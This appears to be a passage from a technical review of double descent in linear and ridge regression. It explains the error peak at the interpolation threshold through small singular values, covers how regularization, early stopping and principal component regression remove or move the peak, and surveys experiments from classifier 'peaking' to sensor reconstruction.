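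| Account | Bias is the error left after averaging over | What diverges at p = n |
|---|---|---|
| Mei and Montanari | label noise | bias and variance |
| d'Ascoli and colleagues | noise, then features, then inputs | noise variance and initialization variance |
| Adlam and Pennington | all three, in no order | inputs × features, and inputs × features × noise |
| Lin and Dobriban | all three, in no order | inputs × features, and inputs × features × noise |

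The entries in the table are compatible. In Adlam and Pennington's terms, d'Ascoli and colleagues' initialization variance is the variance from the features alone plus the variance from the interaction between inputs and features. Their noise variance includes the three-way interaction among inputs, features and label noise. Mei and Montanari's bias is the fully averaged bias plus every variance term that does not involve label noise. Each diverging quantity contains at least one of the two diverging interactions.

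The symmetric decomposition is the best guide to what would remove the peak. Because the divergence comes from an interaction between the features and the training data, averaging the predictions of many models should remove it whether the models differ in their random features or in their training data. If it came from the features alone, only averaging over features would help. Adlam and Pennington's simulations of both procedures agree with the first prediction. Mei and Montanari's convention is more natural, however, for explaining how a given data set and a given set of features lead to a large error, since in practice we have one of each.

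Ordinary linear regression with Gaussian inputs has no random features, but its diverging term is also an interaction, in this case between the inputs and the label noise. If we fix the noise vector ε and average X⁺ε over X, the result is zero wherever the average exists, because X and −X are equally likely. Averaging over ε with X fixed also gives zero.

*Bias-variance decomposition of overparameterized regression with random linear features* (2022) uses the textbook definitions of bias and variance, unlike several earlier studies. It also links the terms of its decomposition to the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training error. For least squares, the Hessian is proportional to XᵀX, so its nonzero eigenvalues are proportional to the squared singular values of X.

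All the accounts place the peak at p = n, where the feature matrix is square and its smallest singular value is closest to zero. They also agree that at this point the pseudo-inverse amplifies both label noise and any part of the labels that the features cannot represent. Even without label noise, the peak therefore disappears only if the model is correctly specified.

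## When the peak shrinks, disappears or moves

The peak disappears if the design matrix has no singular value close to zero, or if the labels have no noise or misfit. Changing where the small singular values appear moves the peak.

### Ridge regression and its best penalty

Ridge regression adds the penalty λ‖b‖² to the squared training error. It uses the same directions as X⁺y, but multiplies the label component along u_k by s_k/(s_k² + λ) instead of 1/s_k. The two factors are nearly equal when s_k is large. As s_k goes to zero, 1/s_k grows without limit, while the ridge factor goes to zero. The ridge factor is largest at s_k = √λ, where it equals 1/(2√λ), so no direction magnifies the noise by more than that. With λ = 4 the maximum is 0.25, whereas the pseudo-inverse typically magnifies noise in the weakest direction of a 100 × 100 Gaussian matrix about 18 times.

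The price is bias, because ridge regression recovers only a fraction s_k²/(s_k² + λ) of the component of β along v_k. For isotropic Gaussian inputs, the direction of β relative to the v's is completely random, so each squared component averages ‖β‖²/p. Adding the squared shortfall and the noise in each direction gives the formula of Nakkiran and colleagues for the expected excess error, the average over X of

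Σ (λ²‖β‖²/p + σ²s_k²)/(s_k² + λ)².

The sum runs over all p directions, with s_k = 0 for those the data do not reach.

To find the best penalty, differentiate with respect to λ. Each term contributes

2(λ‖β‖²/p − σ²) · s_k²/(s_k² + λ)³.

The bracket is the same in every term and the rest is never negative, so the error falls until the bracket reaches zero and rises afterwards. The best penalty is therefore

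λ = pσ²/‖β‖²,

the number of parameters divided by the signal-to-noise ratio. It does not depend on n or on the singular values. In practice we rarely know the SNR, so Nakkiran and colleagues suggest tuning λ on held-out data.

With this penalty the two parts of each term combine, and the excess error becomes the average of

σ² Σ 1/(s_k² + λ).

In the running example, with p = 100, ‖β‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.04, the best λ is 4. For large n and p, the Marchenko–Pastur law turns the average into

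½‖β‖²[δ + √(δ² + 4/SNR)], where δ = 1 − n/p − 1/SNR.

The table compares this limit with the exact unregularized error.

| Samples n | No penalty | Best penalty, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 80 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| 90 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 98 | 3.94 | 0.19 |
| 100 | infinite | 0.18 |
| 102 | 4.00 | 0.17 |
| 110 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| 150 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 200 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The penalty matters within a few dozen samples of the threshold and makes little difference elsewhere. A penalty of 0.04, a hundred times too small, keeps the mean error finite at n = 100, but the error is about 1, no better than always predicting zero.

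### Why more data then never hurts

Nakkiran and colleagues proved that the error with the best penalty λ never rises when we add a sample, for any β, σ, n and p. By Cauchy's interlacing theorem, adding a row to X cannot lower any of the p singular values s_k, provided we list them in order and count the missing ones as zeros. The best λ stays the same, and every term σ²/(s_k² + λ) shrinks as s_k grows. So no term can rise, whatever the data set and the new row, and the average over data sets cannot rise either.

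This works because the missing singular values count as zeros. When a new sample just below the threshold turns a zero into a tiny positive value, the noise term of the pseudo-inverse jumps, but the corresponding ridge term falls only slightly from σ²/λ.

Nakkiran and colleagues showed that any fixed penalty λ above the optimal value also gives a test error that never rises with n. The inequality in their proof holds down to half the optimal value, but smaller penalties have no such guarantee. For isotropic inputs, *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) proves that the error of ridge regression without optimal tuning generally both rises and falls as p/n changes.

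A second theorem by Nakkiran and colleagues concerns larger models. The inputs have D isotropic Gaussian features, and the model uses a random p-dimensional projection of them, so the omitted part of the signal acts as noise. The best penalty is then

λ = D/SNR + D − p,

and the test error, including the noise in the new label, is the average of

(‖β‖²/D) · [λ + Σ λ/(s_k² + λ)],

with p terms in the sum. One more feature lowers λ by 1. It raises none of the existing terms, because the singular values do not fall and λ does, and it adds one new term that is at most 1. The total therefore cannot rise. (The published lemma has an extra factor D/p in the penalty, but the theorem survives the correction.) In Belkin and colleagues' example with 40 samples and 100 features in random order, the error of the tuned model goes from 1.04 with no features to about 0.92 with 40 and 0.66 with all 100. Without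 a penalty, it was infinite at 40.

### Where the guarantee ends

The proof assumes isotropic Gaussian inputs and equally noisy labels for every input. Nakkiran and colleagues give a two-feature counterexample that violates both assumptions. With probability 0.98, the input is (1, 0) and the label is exactly 1. With probability 0.02, the input is (0, 1) and the label is +20 or −20 at random. The best predictor is linear, with coefficients (1, 0), and its mean squared error of 8 comes entirely from the rare noisy inputs.

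With one sample and the best penalty, about 0.17, the expected error is just under 8.157. With two samples and the best penalty, about 0.64, the error is above 8.179. The clean feature needs almost no penalty and the noisy one a very large penalty, but ridge regression applies the same λ to both. A second sample nearly doubles the chance that the data contain a noisy point, which raises the best λ and shrinks the clean coefficient too much.

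"Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent" conjectures that tuned ridge regression never gets worse with more data when the inputs are correlated Gaussians and the noise has constant variance. The short proof for isotropic inputs fails here because the best λ changes with n. The paper derives a sufficient condition for the conjecture and checks it numerically in many cases. It also proves that the result holds with a different penalty, λbᵀΣb, because a change of variables makes the problem isotropic. (The theorem is printed with Σ⁻¹ in the penalty, but the paper's change of variables gives Σ.) This penalty requires the input covariance Σ, which we can estimate without labels.

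Patil and Du (2023), in *Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization*, proved the conjecture in the limit where n and p grow in proportion. Their proof averages the minimum-norm solutions fitted to all subsets of the samples of a given size. In the limit, this average predicts like ridge regression on the full data, with a penalty that depends on the subset size. As data are added, the error at the best subset size stays the same or falls, so the error at the best ridge penalty does too. The result covers labels that are not linear in the features, but it requires the signal-to-noise ratio of the best linear fit to stay constant as p/n varies. The original conjecture, which covers every finite n and p, appears to be still open.

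The equivalence also shows why averaging unregularized fits removes the peak, as in Adlam and Pennington's simulations. Each fit uses fewer than n samples, which moves it away from the interpolation threshold if p is close to n.

### Noiseless labels and gradient descent

Without label noise or omitted features, the test error consists only of the bias ‖β‖²(1 − n/p), which has no peak. This holds for the exact minimum-norm solution, which gradient descent only approaches as the number of steps grows.

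Kuzborskij, Szepesvári and colleagues, in *On the Role of Optimization in Double Descent*, studied what happens when gradient descent stops after T steps. Let α be the step size for the training error averaged over samples. Started from zero, gradient descent recovers a fraction

1 − (1 − αs_k²/n)^T

of the component of the noiseless solution along v_k. Directions with large singular values converge in a few steps, and directions with tiny ones hardly move. Kuzborskij and colleagues prove an upper bound on the excess error whose main term, without label noise, is (1 − αs²/n)^(2T) times the squared distance from the starting point to β, where s is the smallest nonzero singular value. This bound peaks at the threshold. They also saw a peak in a noiseless simulation with 20 samples and up to 100 features, and concluded that without label noise, double descent comes from the optimization alone.

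A peak in an upper bound need not be a peak in the error, however. The bound treats β as if it lay entirely along the weakest direction. For isotropic Gaussian inputs β has no preferred direction, and averaging over all of them gives

(‖β‖²/p) Σ (1 − αs_k²/n)^(2T).

With 100 samples, α = 0.05 and T = 1,000, the error from unlearned directions is about 0.06‖β‖² at 100 parameters, because only a few such directions remain. At 110 parameters, the null space alone contributes 0.09‖β‖², so the error rises smoothly through the threshold. Slow convergence can cause a visible peak when the signal lies along weak directions, but it does not in the correctly specified isotropic model.

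The slow convergence helps when the labels are noisy. T steps multiply the noise along u_k by the recovered fraction divided by s_k, which is at most √(αT/n). Stopping early therefore limits the noise much as a ridge penalty of about n/(αT) does. In the running example at n = p = 100, with α = 0.05, the excess error is about 0.22 after 1,000 steps and just under 0.19 after 300, close to the 0.18 of the best ridge penalty. Kuzborskij and colleagues expect early stopping to help but do not prove it. The noise terms in their bound for noisy labels do not depend on T, so the bound does not show the benefit.

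### Principal component regression

Principal component regression fits coefficients only along the k directions in which the training inputs vary most, so it never divides by the smallest singular values. Curth and colleagues used it in their digit experiment. In the running example at n = p = 100, dropping the ten weakest of the 100 directions gives an excess error of about 0.24, of which 0.10 is bias from the missing directions and 0.14 is variance.

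To avoid the peak, the directions have to be chosen from the sample. Keeping the p features with the highest true variance still leaves an n × p Gaussian matrix, which is badly conditioned when p is close to n.

Gedon, Ribeiro and Schön (2024), in *No Double Descent in Principal Component Regression*, proved the corresponding limit for data with a low-dimensional structure. Their inputs mix a few hidden variables with isotropic noise, so the covariance has d directions with raised variance and equal variance in all the rest. The labels depend on the hidden variables. The variance in the limiting formula contains an integral of 1/x over the Marchenko–Pastur density, where x stands for s²/n, starting at a cutoff that depends on k. The integral is zero for k up to d. For larger k it covers only the upper part of the density, which excludes the region near x = 0 that produces the peak as long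 as the cutoff is well above zero. As k approaches the full number of directions, the cutoff falls and the variance rises. Huang, Hogg and Villar also found that this kind of dimension reduction avoids the divergence for some data models.

The method depends on the sample directions resembling the true ones. Gedon and colleagues recall that, when the background variance is 1, this requires a spike to have variance above 1 + √γ. Below that, the corresponding sample direction is, in the limit, perpendicular to the true one, and the regression discards the signal along with the noise. At the interpolation threshold, where γ = 1, the spike's variance must exceed twice the background variance. Their guarantees hold in the limit of large n and p and give no finite-sample bounds.

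For isotropic inputs, tuned ridge regression has the lowest limiting error of all methods that replace 1/s by some other function of s, which is why it beats both early stopping and dropping directions in the example. *Beyond weak convergence of signed spectral measures* (2026) shows that this holds with correlated inputs exactly when the signal's average squared coefficient is the same at every nonzero variance. If the signal is concentrated in a few strong directions, as in Gedon and colleagues' model, some other function of s does better.

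### A fixed penalty moves the peak

Ridge regression with a fixed penalty still has a peak in its variance. For isotropic inputs the variance is σ² times the sum of s_k²/(s_k² + λ)². Write V for this sum. In the limit of large n and p, with f = n/p and a = λ/p,

V = ½[(1 + f + a)/√((1 − f − a)² + 4a) − 1].

At a = 0 this is the unregularized variance, which diverges at n = p. For positive λ, V has its maximum at

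n = p + λ,

where it equals ½[√(1 + p/λ) − 1]. So the peak becomes lower as λ grows, and it moves into the underparameterized regime. In the running example with λ = 4, the variance peaks at 104 samples with a value of about 0.08. The total error does not peak, because the bias falls faster than the variance rises. When the penalty is well below half the best one, the bias can be too small to hide the peak.

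*Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent* (Li and Sonthalia, 2024) reports a peak where there are more samples than parameters. Unlike in ordinary regression, the noise is in the inputs, not the labels. The clean inputs all lie along a single direction, and the target depends only on the clean part. The signal is strong, with a total squared length of n. There are many dimensions, the input noise has variance 1/p in each feature, and the penalty µ² is fixed. When p is fixed and n varies, the error has a local maximum at p/n = 1/(1 + µ²), which is two samples per parameter for µ = 1.

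Li and Sonthalia attribute the peak's location to a misalignment between the targets and the singular vectors of the training matrix, which the ridge penalty creates. The location can also be explained more simply from their formula. After rescaling the noise to variance 1, the penalty is λ = µ²p, and the peak is at n = p + λ. For large p, if the squared length of the target along the signal direction is 1, the error reduces to (1 + V)/p, where V is the ordinary noise amplification of ridge regression. With 1,000 parameters and µ = 1, the error at the peak is about 0.0012, only 20% above its limit of 0.0010 with unlimited data. With µ = 0.1 it is about 0.0055, and as µ goes to zero the peak becomes infinite and returns to n = p.

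Singular values therefore still account for this peak, but through the ridge factor s/(s² + λ), and none of them needs to be tiny. In the same study, Li and Sonthalia found that a long estimate does not always mean a large error. With n fixed at 1,000 and p varied, the error peaked for µ = 0.1 but not for 0.2 or 0.5, while the length of the estimate still peaked at p/n = 1/(1 + µ²) for larger penalties.

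### Data that fill only some directions

The threshold n = p assumes X has full rank. If the inputs lie exactly in an r-dimensional subspace, only r directions need fitting, and the peak moves to n = r. The other p − r directions make no difference, since the minimum-norm solution is zero along them.

Test error can have an extra peak when inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, as in the analysis by Richards and colleagues. Nakkiran and colleagues saw one in a simulation with 30 features, 15 with variance 10 and 15 with variance 1, where nearly all of the signal was in one of the weak features. Averaged over 5,000 trials, the unregularized error peaked around 15 samples and again at 30. The first peak occurs because the 15 strong features reach their own threshold, where the signal in the weak feature acts as noise. The formulas for correlated inputs give an excess error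 of about 1.4 with 5 samples, 2.0 with 15 and 1.9 with 20, before the climb to the main peak, compared with a null error of 1.1. Tuned ridge regression removed both peaks, although the best penalty was different at each sample size.

Li and Sonthalia's second example puts the only peak below p/n = 1, this time without any penalty. A fraction π of the samples are isotropic Gaussian vectors. The rest all lie along one fixed direction z, with random lengths, and the labels are noisy. In the limit, the noise part of the excess error for p/n < π is

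πγ/(π − γ)

per unit of σ², so it diverges when γ = π. With 100 parameters and half of the samples along z, the peak is at 200 samples.

The rank of X explains why the peak moves. The samples along z together determine only one coefficient, so the πn isotropic samples have to determine the rest. These form a nearly square matrix when πn is close to p. In the example, there are 150 samples and 100 coefficients, but X has rank 76 and cannot determine them all. The small singular values appear where the peak does, so the explanation from the pseudo-inverse still holds.

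### Designed peaks

Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) show in *Multiple Descent* how to place peaks almost at will by choosing the data. They keep n fixed, add features one at a time and set β to zero, so all the excess error is amplified label noise. Beyond the threshold, adding a standard Gaussian feature can make the error fall. Adding a feature whose values lie in three narrow clusters, one at zero and the others at equal distances on either side, can make it rise. By alternating the two kinds of feature, they can produce any number of peaks.

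Below the threshold their result is more restrictive. With fewer parameters than samples and X of full rank, adding a feature never lowers the error from label noise, whatever the feature's distribution. The increase can be arbitrarily large, as the clustered feature shows. With probability 3⁻ⁿ, every training value of the feature falls in the cluster at zero. The new column of X is then almost zero, and so is the smallest singular value. The fit divides noise by this singular value to get a coefficient, and the prediction for a test input from an outer cluster multiplies that coefficient by a number that is not small. As the clusters become narrower, the error in this rare case grows without limit and dominates the mean.

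Chen and colleagues also report multiple peaks below the threshold, but for a different quantity, the error divided by p². They divide by p² to compare sums over different numbers of features, but the result is not the error of any prediction, so these peaks are weak evidence about test error. They add that complicated curves rarely occur outside such constructions, and attribute the usual shapes to how typical data interact with the fitting method.

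Li and Sonthalia's mixture is consistent with the theorem that adding features never helps below the threshold. The theorem requires X to have full rank, and their X lacks it beyond the peak.

### Quantum features

Meyer and colleagues study double descent in quantum extreme learning machines. In these models, a fixed quantum circuit processes the input, measurements of the circuit produce a list of numbers, and a linear layer, the only trained part, predicts the labels from those numbers. Training is therefore linear regression on p fixed, correlated features, and the peak again comes from inverting a nearly square feature matrix.

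Their theory concerns two properties of the features, the first of which determines whether the peak stays at γ = 1. This property is how fast the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of all the features' pairwise products grows with p, after the features are rescaled to be isotropic. If the eigenvalue grows more slowly than p, the underparameterized error follows the usual σ²/(1 − γ) curve, which diverges at γ = 1. If it grows faster, so that many products of features vary together, the peak can move. The features in Li and Sonthalia's mixture also depend on each other strongly enough to move the peak.

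The second property is the condition number of the true covariance Σ of the features, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue. Far above the threshold, Meyer and colleagues bound the noise part of the error by a quantity proportional to this ratio. The condition number of X is a separate quantity that spikes at the threshold even when Σ is perfectly conditioned, so a well-conditioned Σ tightens the bound but does not remove the peak.

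They then work out how the circuit's design affects Σ. Scaling the inputs down by some factor before they enter the circuit increases the condition number at least in proportion to the square of that factor. Scaling them up lowers it to a minimum set by the circuit. Feeding the input into the circuit repeatedly can also help if the repetitions add variation in the weakest directions. The number of measurements also matters. Each feature is an average over m quantum measurements, and the random error in that average adds a term proportional to 1/m to the diagonal of Σ. This term has the same form as a ridge penalty, and it improves the conditioning and weakens the correlations that could shift the peak.

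Measurement error is not fully comparable to ridge regression, because it also adds noise to the features the model predicts from. A better condition number only lowers an upper bound on the error. Whether fewer measurements lower the error depends on whether the benefit of better conditioning outweighs the harm from noisier features.

### Reconstructing a field from a few sensors

Reduced-order models give an even more direct view of the singular values. These models describe a large physical system with a few patterns, or modes. Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026), in *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, used weekly maps of sea surface temperature with 44,219 grid points. They computed the 100 leading modes from 1,381 training maps, then reconstructed whole maps from temperatures at a few points, called sensors. Each sensor is a row of the design matrix and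 each mode is a column, so sensors correspond to samples and modes to parameters.

The experiments covered all 16 combinations of four choices: optimized or random sensor positions, measurement noise or none, full maps or maps made only of the 100 modes, and the pseudo-inverse or a regularized estimator. The error spiked near 100 sensors only with the pseudo-inverse, and only when the readings contained something the modes could not represent, either noise or the smaller modes left out of the model. Without noise, and with maps made only of the 100 modes, the pseudo-inverse reconstructed the maps exactly given 100 or more sensors, as in noiseless, correctly specified linear regression.

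Klishin and colleagues plotted the error alongside the eigenvalues of the matrix that the pseudo-inverse inverts (the squared singular values). With optimized sensor positions, the smallest eigenvalue fell to about 10⁻⁷ as the number of sensors reached 100, and the error rose to about ten times the natural variability of the data. With random positions, an eigenvalue of about 10⁻⁸ appeared at the 24th sensor, far from the threshold, and the error spiked there. At 100 sensors, the smallest eigenvalue was about 10⁻¹⁰ and the error was more than 100 times the natural variability.

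The early spike came from one badly placed sensor. All 100 modes are close to zero at its location, so its row of the matrix is very short. When a matrix has fewer rows than columns, its smallest singular value can be no larger than the length of its shortest row, so one such row is enough to cause a spike. The spike at 100 comes from the sensors collectively. A 100-dimensional space has room for only 100 perpendicular rows, so the rows of the last few sensors have to be nearly combinations of the others. A good placement method balances each sensor's strength against its overlap with the rest, but this only postpones the small eigenvalues until the number of sensors approaches 100.

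Klishin and colleagues computed the expected error directly from the modes, the chosen sensor positions and the noise level, without averaging over random matrices or fitting any parameters. Their curves matched the measured ones in all 16 cases, including the small jumps at individual sensors. Their regularized estimator is ridge regression with a larger penalty on modes that vary less. It kept every eigenvalue away from zero, and the error declined steadily as the number of sensors increased. They recommend using it with fewer sensors than modes, because the calculation is least stable when the two numbers are equal, as they commonly are in practice.

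## Controlled experiments with linear models

Researchers saw the peak in experiments on two-class classification about thirty years before the term "double descent" existed. Linear regression gives a simple classifier for this task by labeling the classes +1 and −1, computing the minimum-norm solution X⁺y, and classifying a new input by the sign of its prediction.

### Early observations of the peak

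According to *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, Vallet and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 1989 by plotting the pseudo-inverse classifier's error on artificial data against the number of training samples. In *Solving the problem of overfitting of the pseudo-inverse solution for classification learning*, Vallet, Cailton and Refregier (1989) reported that the classifier can fit its training examples very well and still generalize poorly, which they attributed to the spread of the eigenvalues of the inputs' covariance matrix. In 1990 Opper and colleagues proved, for particular settings with very large p, that the pseudo-inverse solution improves as soon as n/p moves away from 1.

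*Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity* (Loog, Viering and Mey, 2019) named Robert Duin as probably the first to show the peak empirically, but *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) dates the first demonstration to 1989. Duin went beyond artificial data in 2000, when he plotted error against the number of features on real datasets and got curves much like those that Belkin, Hsu and colleagues later made famous.

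Pattern-recognition researchers called the effect "peaking". *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) warns that the same word also describes a classifier's tendency to get worse once it has too many features. An example on the blog 37steps shows both effects, using 50 training samples and features that each carry less information than the last. Every classifier eventually gets worse as the number of features grows, but only Fisher's linear discriminant, which is equivalent to least squares for two classes, has a sharp error peak at exactly 50 features.

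Skurichina and Duin (1999), in *Regularisation of Linear Classifiers by Adding Redundant Features*, showed that adding uninformative random features lowers the error when n is close to p, which is a second descent. The error falls because many noise columns add roughly the same amount to every diagonal entry of XXᵀ, much as a ridge penalty does.

In the experiments by Duin and Skurichina, the test error of the linear support vector machine (SVM) had no peak. When the classes are separable, an SVM finds the shortest coefficient vector b for which every label times its prediction is at least 1. The minimum-norm solution makes each of these products exactly 1. Any vector that meets these equalities also meets the inequalities, so the SVM's vector is never longer than the minimum-norm solution. At n = p, only one vector meets the equalities, but a whole region of vectors meets the inequalities.

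A much larger collection of learning curves fits this pattern. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, trained 28 classification methods on up to 265 real datasets at many sample sizes. They called a curve ill-behaved if more data significantly increased the error at some point, or if the gains did not steadily diminish. About 14% of all curves were ill-behaved, including 37.7% of those for linear discriminant analysis, 17.0% for ridge classification and 5.7% for the linear SVM. These shares include irregular shapes other than peaks, so they are upper limits on how often each method peaks.

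### Which part of the data causes the rise

Krijthe and Loog (2016), in *The Peaking Phenomenon in Semi-supervised Learning*, studied two Gaussian classes with identity covariance and means a distance δ apart. For n > p they give an approximate error rate for Fisher's discriminant, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below

−(δ/2)/√(AB), where A = 1 + 4p/(δ²n) and B = 1/(1 − γ).

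A accounts for the error from estimating the class means, and B for the error from estimating the covariance. B is 1 + γ/(1 − γ), where γ/(1 − γ) is the variance of linear regression per unit of σ². With p = 50 and δ = 4, the best possible error rate is 2.3%. The formula gives 4.6% with 200 samples, 9% with 100 and 23% with 60. An error rate cannot diverge as the squared error does, but it tends to 50%, the same as random guessing, as n falls to the threshold of 50.

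A 1998 analysis by Raudys and Duin covers the case of fewer samples than dimensions (n < p). More samples lower the error by improving the estimated means and letting the classifier use more directions. But the smallest eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are hard to estimate and strongly affect the pseudo-inverse, which raises the error.

Krijthe and Loog tested this account by measuring the effects of two extra samples' inputs and labels separately. Adding only the inputs typically raised the error for n < p, while adding only the labels always lowered it. The two changes added up to almost exactly the effect of two complete samples, so the rise comes from the inputs.

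They then added two complete samples but kept the rank of the covariance matrix fixed by using only the eigenvectors with the n largest eigenvalues. The extra data then tended to lower the error, so the harm comes from the new, poorly measured directions. On eight benchmark datasets, the error before the peak likewise rose faster with unlabelled data than with labelled data.

### Simulations against the formulas

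Nakkiran checked the formulas in simulations with p = 1,000, ‖β‖ = 1 and σ = 0.1. At each sample size, he plotted the errors of single runs and the mean test error of 50 runs alongside the theoretical curve, and found close agreement. According to the formulas, the lowest excess error before the peak is 0.19, at 900 samples, and the error rises to about 1.1 at 990 samples. Nakkiran's curve uses the large-p approximation, which gives 1.0 at 990 samples.

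The chi-square results for Gaussian data give the expected scatter between single runs. At 900 samples, the standard deviation across runs is about 0.02, a tenth of the mean, so an average of 50 runs is accurate to within a few percent. At 990 samples, the standard deviation is about 0.6, more than half of the mean. At 1,000 samples, the median excess error is about 22 and the mean is infinite. In a typical batch of 50 runs at this size, the worst run has an error above 30,000, which adds more than 600 to the average.

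Hastie and colleagues plotted finite-sample errors for n = 200 over their limiting curves, with γ = p/n ranging from well below 1 to well above it. The points follow the curves, as predicted by the exact formula, which gives a variance only 5% above the limit at p = 220 and 0.5% above it at p = 400. For their latent-space model, they averaged each point over 100 simulated data sets.

They also tested non-Gaussian features. Each feature was a(|t| − b), where t is a random weighted sum of 100 Gaussian inputs and a and b are constants. These features are uncorrelated with every input, yet the error followed the curve for p independent Gaussian features, as their theorem predicts.

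All these simulations draw data from the distributions that the theory assumes. They show that the limits are accurate at moderate sizes, but not whether real data behave the same way.

### Removing one factor at a time

Schaeffer and colleagues took up that question in the ICLR Blogposts article cited in the first section. As that section showed, the error on a test input x, apart from the null-space part, is the sum over k of a product of three factors,

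(1/s_k) · (x·v_k) · (u_k·e).

Here the residual vector e, the part of the training labels that the best linear model cannot predict, replaces the label noise.

The experiments used one synthetic dataset, with labels from a known linear model, and three real ones chosen because they were easy to obtain: California Housing, Diabetes and WHO Life Expectancy. Each experiment kept the features fixed and varied the number of training samples. In all four datasets, the test error spiked at the interpolation threshold, and the smallest nonzero singular value of the training feature matrix was lowest near the same point. Further runs removed one factor at a time.

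| Factor | Change to the experiment | Effect on the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1/s_k | Set all singular values of X below a cutoff to zero | Shrinks or disappears |
| x·v_k | Project the test inputs onto the leading directions of the training data | Shrinks or disappears |
| u_k·e | Fit a linear model to the whole dataset and use its predictions as the labels | Disappears |

An earlier preprint of the study states more simply that removing any of the factors prevents double descent on every dataset. The more cautious wording is better because the result depends on the cutoff. The Marchenko–Pastur law gives the excess error for the running example, with 100 parameters and σ² = 0.04. With a cutoff of 0.5, the error still rises from 0.37 at 80 samples to about 0.52 at 100. With a cutoff of 2, it falls from 0.33 to 0.24 over the same range, and the peak disappears.

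The first two tests must give the same test error if they drop the same directions and keep the original test labels. The fitted coefficients are a sum of pieces along the directions v_k, and the prediction is the dot product of x with that sum, so deleting the weak directions from the coefficients gives exactly the same prediction as deleting them from x.

Relabelling the data is the most informative of the three tests because it removes the peak while leaving X unchanged. The singular values near the threshold are as small as before, so small singular values alone are not enough to cause a peak.

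The experiments show that the inputs and labels in these real datasets had enough of all three factors to produce a spike without a Gaussian model. They cannot test the error formula itself, because it is an identity and setting a factor to zero has to remove that factor's contribution. The null-space term, which the relabelling leaves in place, produced no peak of its own. The evidence is limited to three small tabular datasets, though. California Housing has eight features and Diabetes ten, so their thresholds are at about 8 and 10 samples, far from the large-p limit.

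With fewer samples than parameters, test error stayed high on the WHO data but was low on the other three datasets. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this difference to the null-space term, which depends on how the true coefficients lie relative to the training inputs and so can differ between datasets with similar peaks.

They also tried enlarging the factors instead of removing them. Moving test inputs along the directions with the smallest singular values sharply increased the test error. Shifting the training residuals along the matching u_k raised the test error by a factor of 10 to 1,000 without changing the training error. The two-by-two example in the first section shows the same effect.

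### Residuals that are not noise

The error formula does not require e to be random. Schaeffer and colleagues list three possible sources of residuals: noisy labels, a relation that the model class cannot express, and missing features. Only the first involves chance in the labels. They use this to explain a peak that other researchers had found in a small neural network without label noise, which the next section describes.

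The effect appears even in a one-parameter model. Suppose every label is exactly 1, the input x is standard normal, and the model is y = bx with no constant term. The best slope is 0, because x is as often positive as negative, and this leaves a residual of 1 on every sample. A fit to a single sample x₁ gives b = 1/x₁, so an input of 0.1 leads to a slope of 10. The mean of b² is infinite, as it would be if the labels were random noise.

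This agrees with the random-features theory and with the sea-temperature experiment, where the modes left out of the model were enough to cause a spike.

### Outliers in the training data

Experiments with outliers cover the opposite case, in which the residuals are far larger than the signal. Werner (2026), in *Double descent for least-squares interpolation on contaminated data*, simulated 50 training samples with between 5 and 5,000 features, of which at most 20 affected the label. In one version he added 100 to between 10% and 50% of the training labels. In another he left the labels unchanged and added 100 to a tenth of the entries in between 10% and 50% of the rows of X. The test data had no outliers, and each curve is an average over 500 repetitions.

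The minimum-norm fit's test error peaked at p = n. With clean data and an SNR of 2 or more, the error first fell to a minimum at 20 features, as in the usual double-descent curve. Contaminated inputs changed the curves very little. With contaminated labels, the first descent disappeared, and the error kept rising up to 50 features and then kept falling up to 5,000 features.

For isotropic Gaussian inputs and a fixed error vector ε, the average noise error above the threshold is ‖ε‖²/(p − n − 1). If five labels are each off by 100, ‖ε‖² is 50,000 and the noise error is about 5,600 at 60 features and 10 at 5,000. In one of Werner's settings, the 20 true coefficients are standard normal, so the signal ‖β‖² averages only 20. Going from 5 to 20 features captures about 15 more of ‖β‖² but raises the noise error from about 115 to 690, so the test error has no first descent.

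Werner concludes that the minimum-norm fit is surprisingly robust, because at large p it had lower error than several methods designed to resist outliers. But the formulas suggest that the fit does little harm at that size mainly because it predicts values close to zero. With 50 samples and 5,000 isotropic features, the row space captures only 1% of ‖β‖², so even with clean labels the excess error is about 19.8, compared with a null error of 20.

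An experiment that changed the mean of the features from 0 to 5 supports this reading. With mean 0, the error with contaminated labels fell after the peak to below its level with few features, but with mean 5 it fell only to about that level. Features with a shared nonzero mean can act as a constant term, so the model can learn the upward shift that the outliers cause in the average label, a shift that is absent from the clean test data.

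Two of the alternatives show how the fitting method affects the peak. Werner minimized the Huber loss, which penalizes large residuals less than squared error does, using at most 100 steps of gradient descent. The peak on clean data was much lower, but early stopping probably explains part of the difference, because the runs near p = n reached the 100-step limit. Another method selected the 25 samples that looked cleanest and computed the minimum-norm solution from those alone. When half of the labels were contaminated, its error peaked at 20 features instead of 50. The threshold for a fit to 25 samples should be at 25 features, and 20 was one of the two tested values closest to that.

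### Recurrent networks without a peak

Moakher, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization in Representation Models via Random Matrix Theory*, found a linear model that has no peak in test error even when the number of parameters passes the number of samples. They studied echo state networks, which read a sequence one number at a time and keep a state of p numbers. At each step the network multiplies the state by a fixed random matrix and adds the new input times a fixed random vector. Training changes only the final linear layer, which predicts the label from the last state.

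In the linear version of the echo state network, the last state is a fixed matrix times the input sequence, so training is ridge regression on p transformed features, with a penalty that can be very small. Moakher and colleagues compared this network with random projections of the same kind of input. As they increased p/n, the error of the random projections had a clear peak near p/n = 1, but the error of the echo state network did not.

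Their formula for the variance, σ²α/(1 − α), diverges when α reaches 1. In the notation used earlier for correlated inputs, α is F/n, which tends to r/n as the penalty shrinks to zero, where r is the rank of the features' covariance. Random projections have full rank, so r grows with p and reaches n at the usual threshold. In the recurrent network, the influence of an input shrinks exponentially with its age, because each step multiplies it by the random matrix. Only the most recent inputs matter, so r stays well below n however large the state is.

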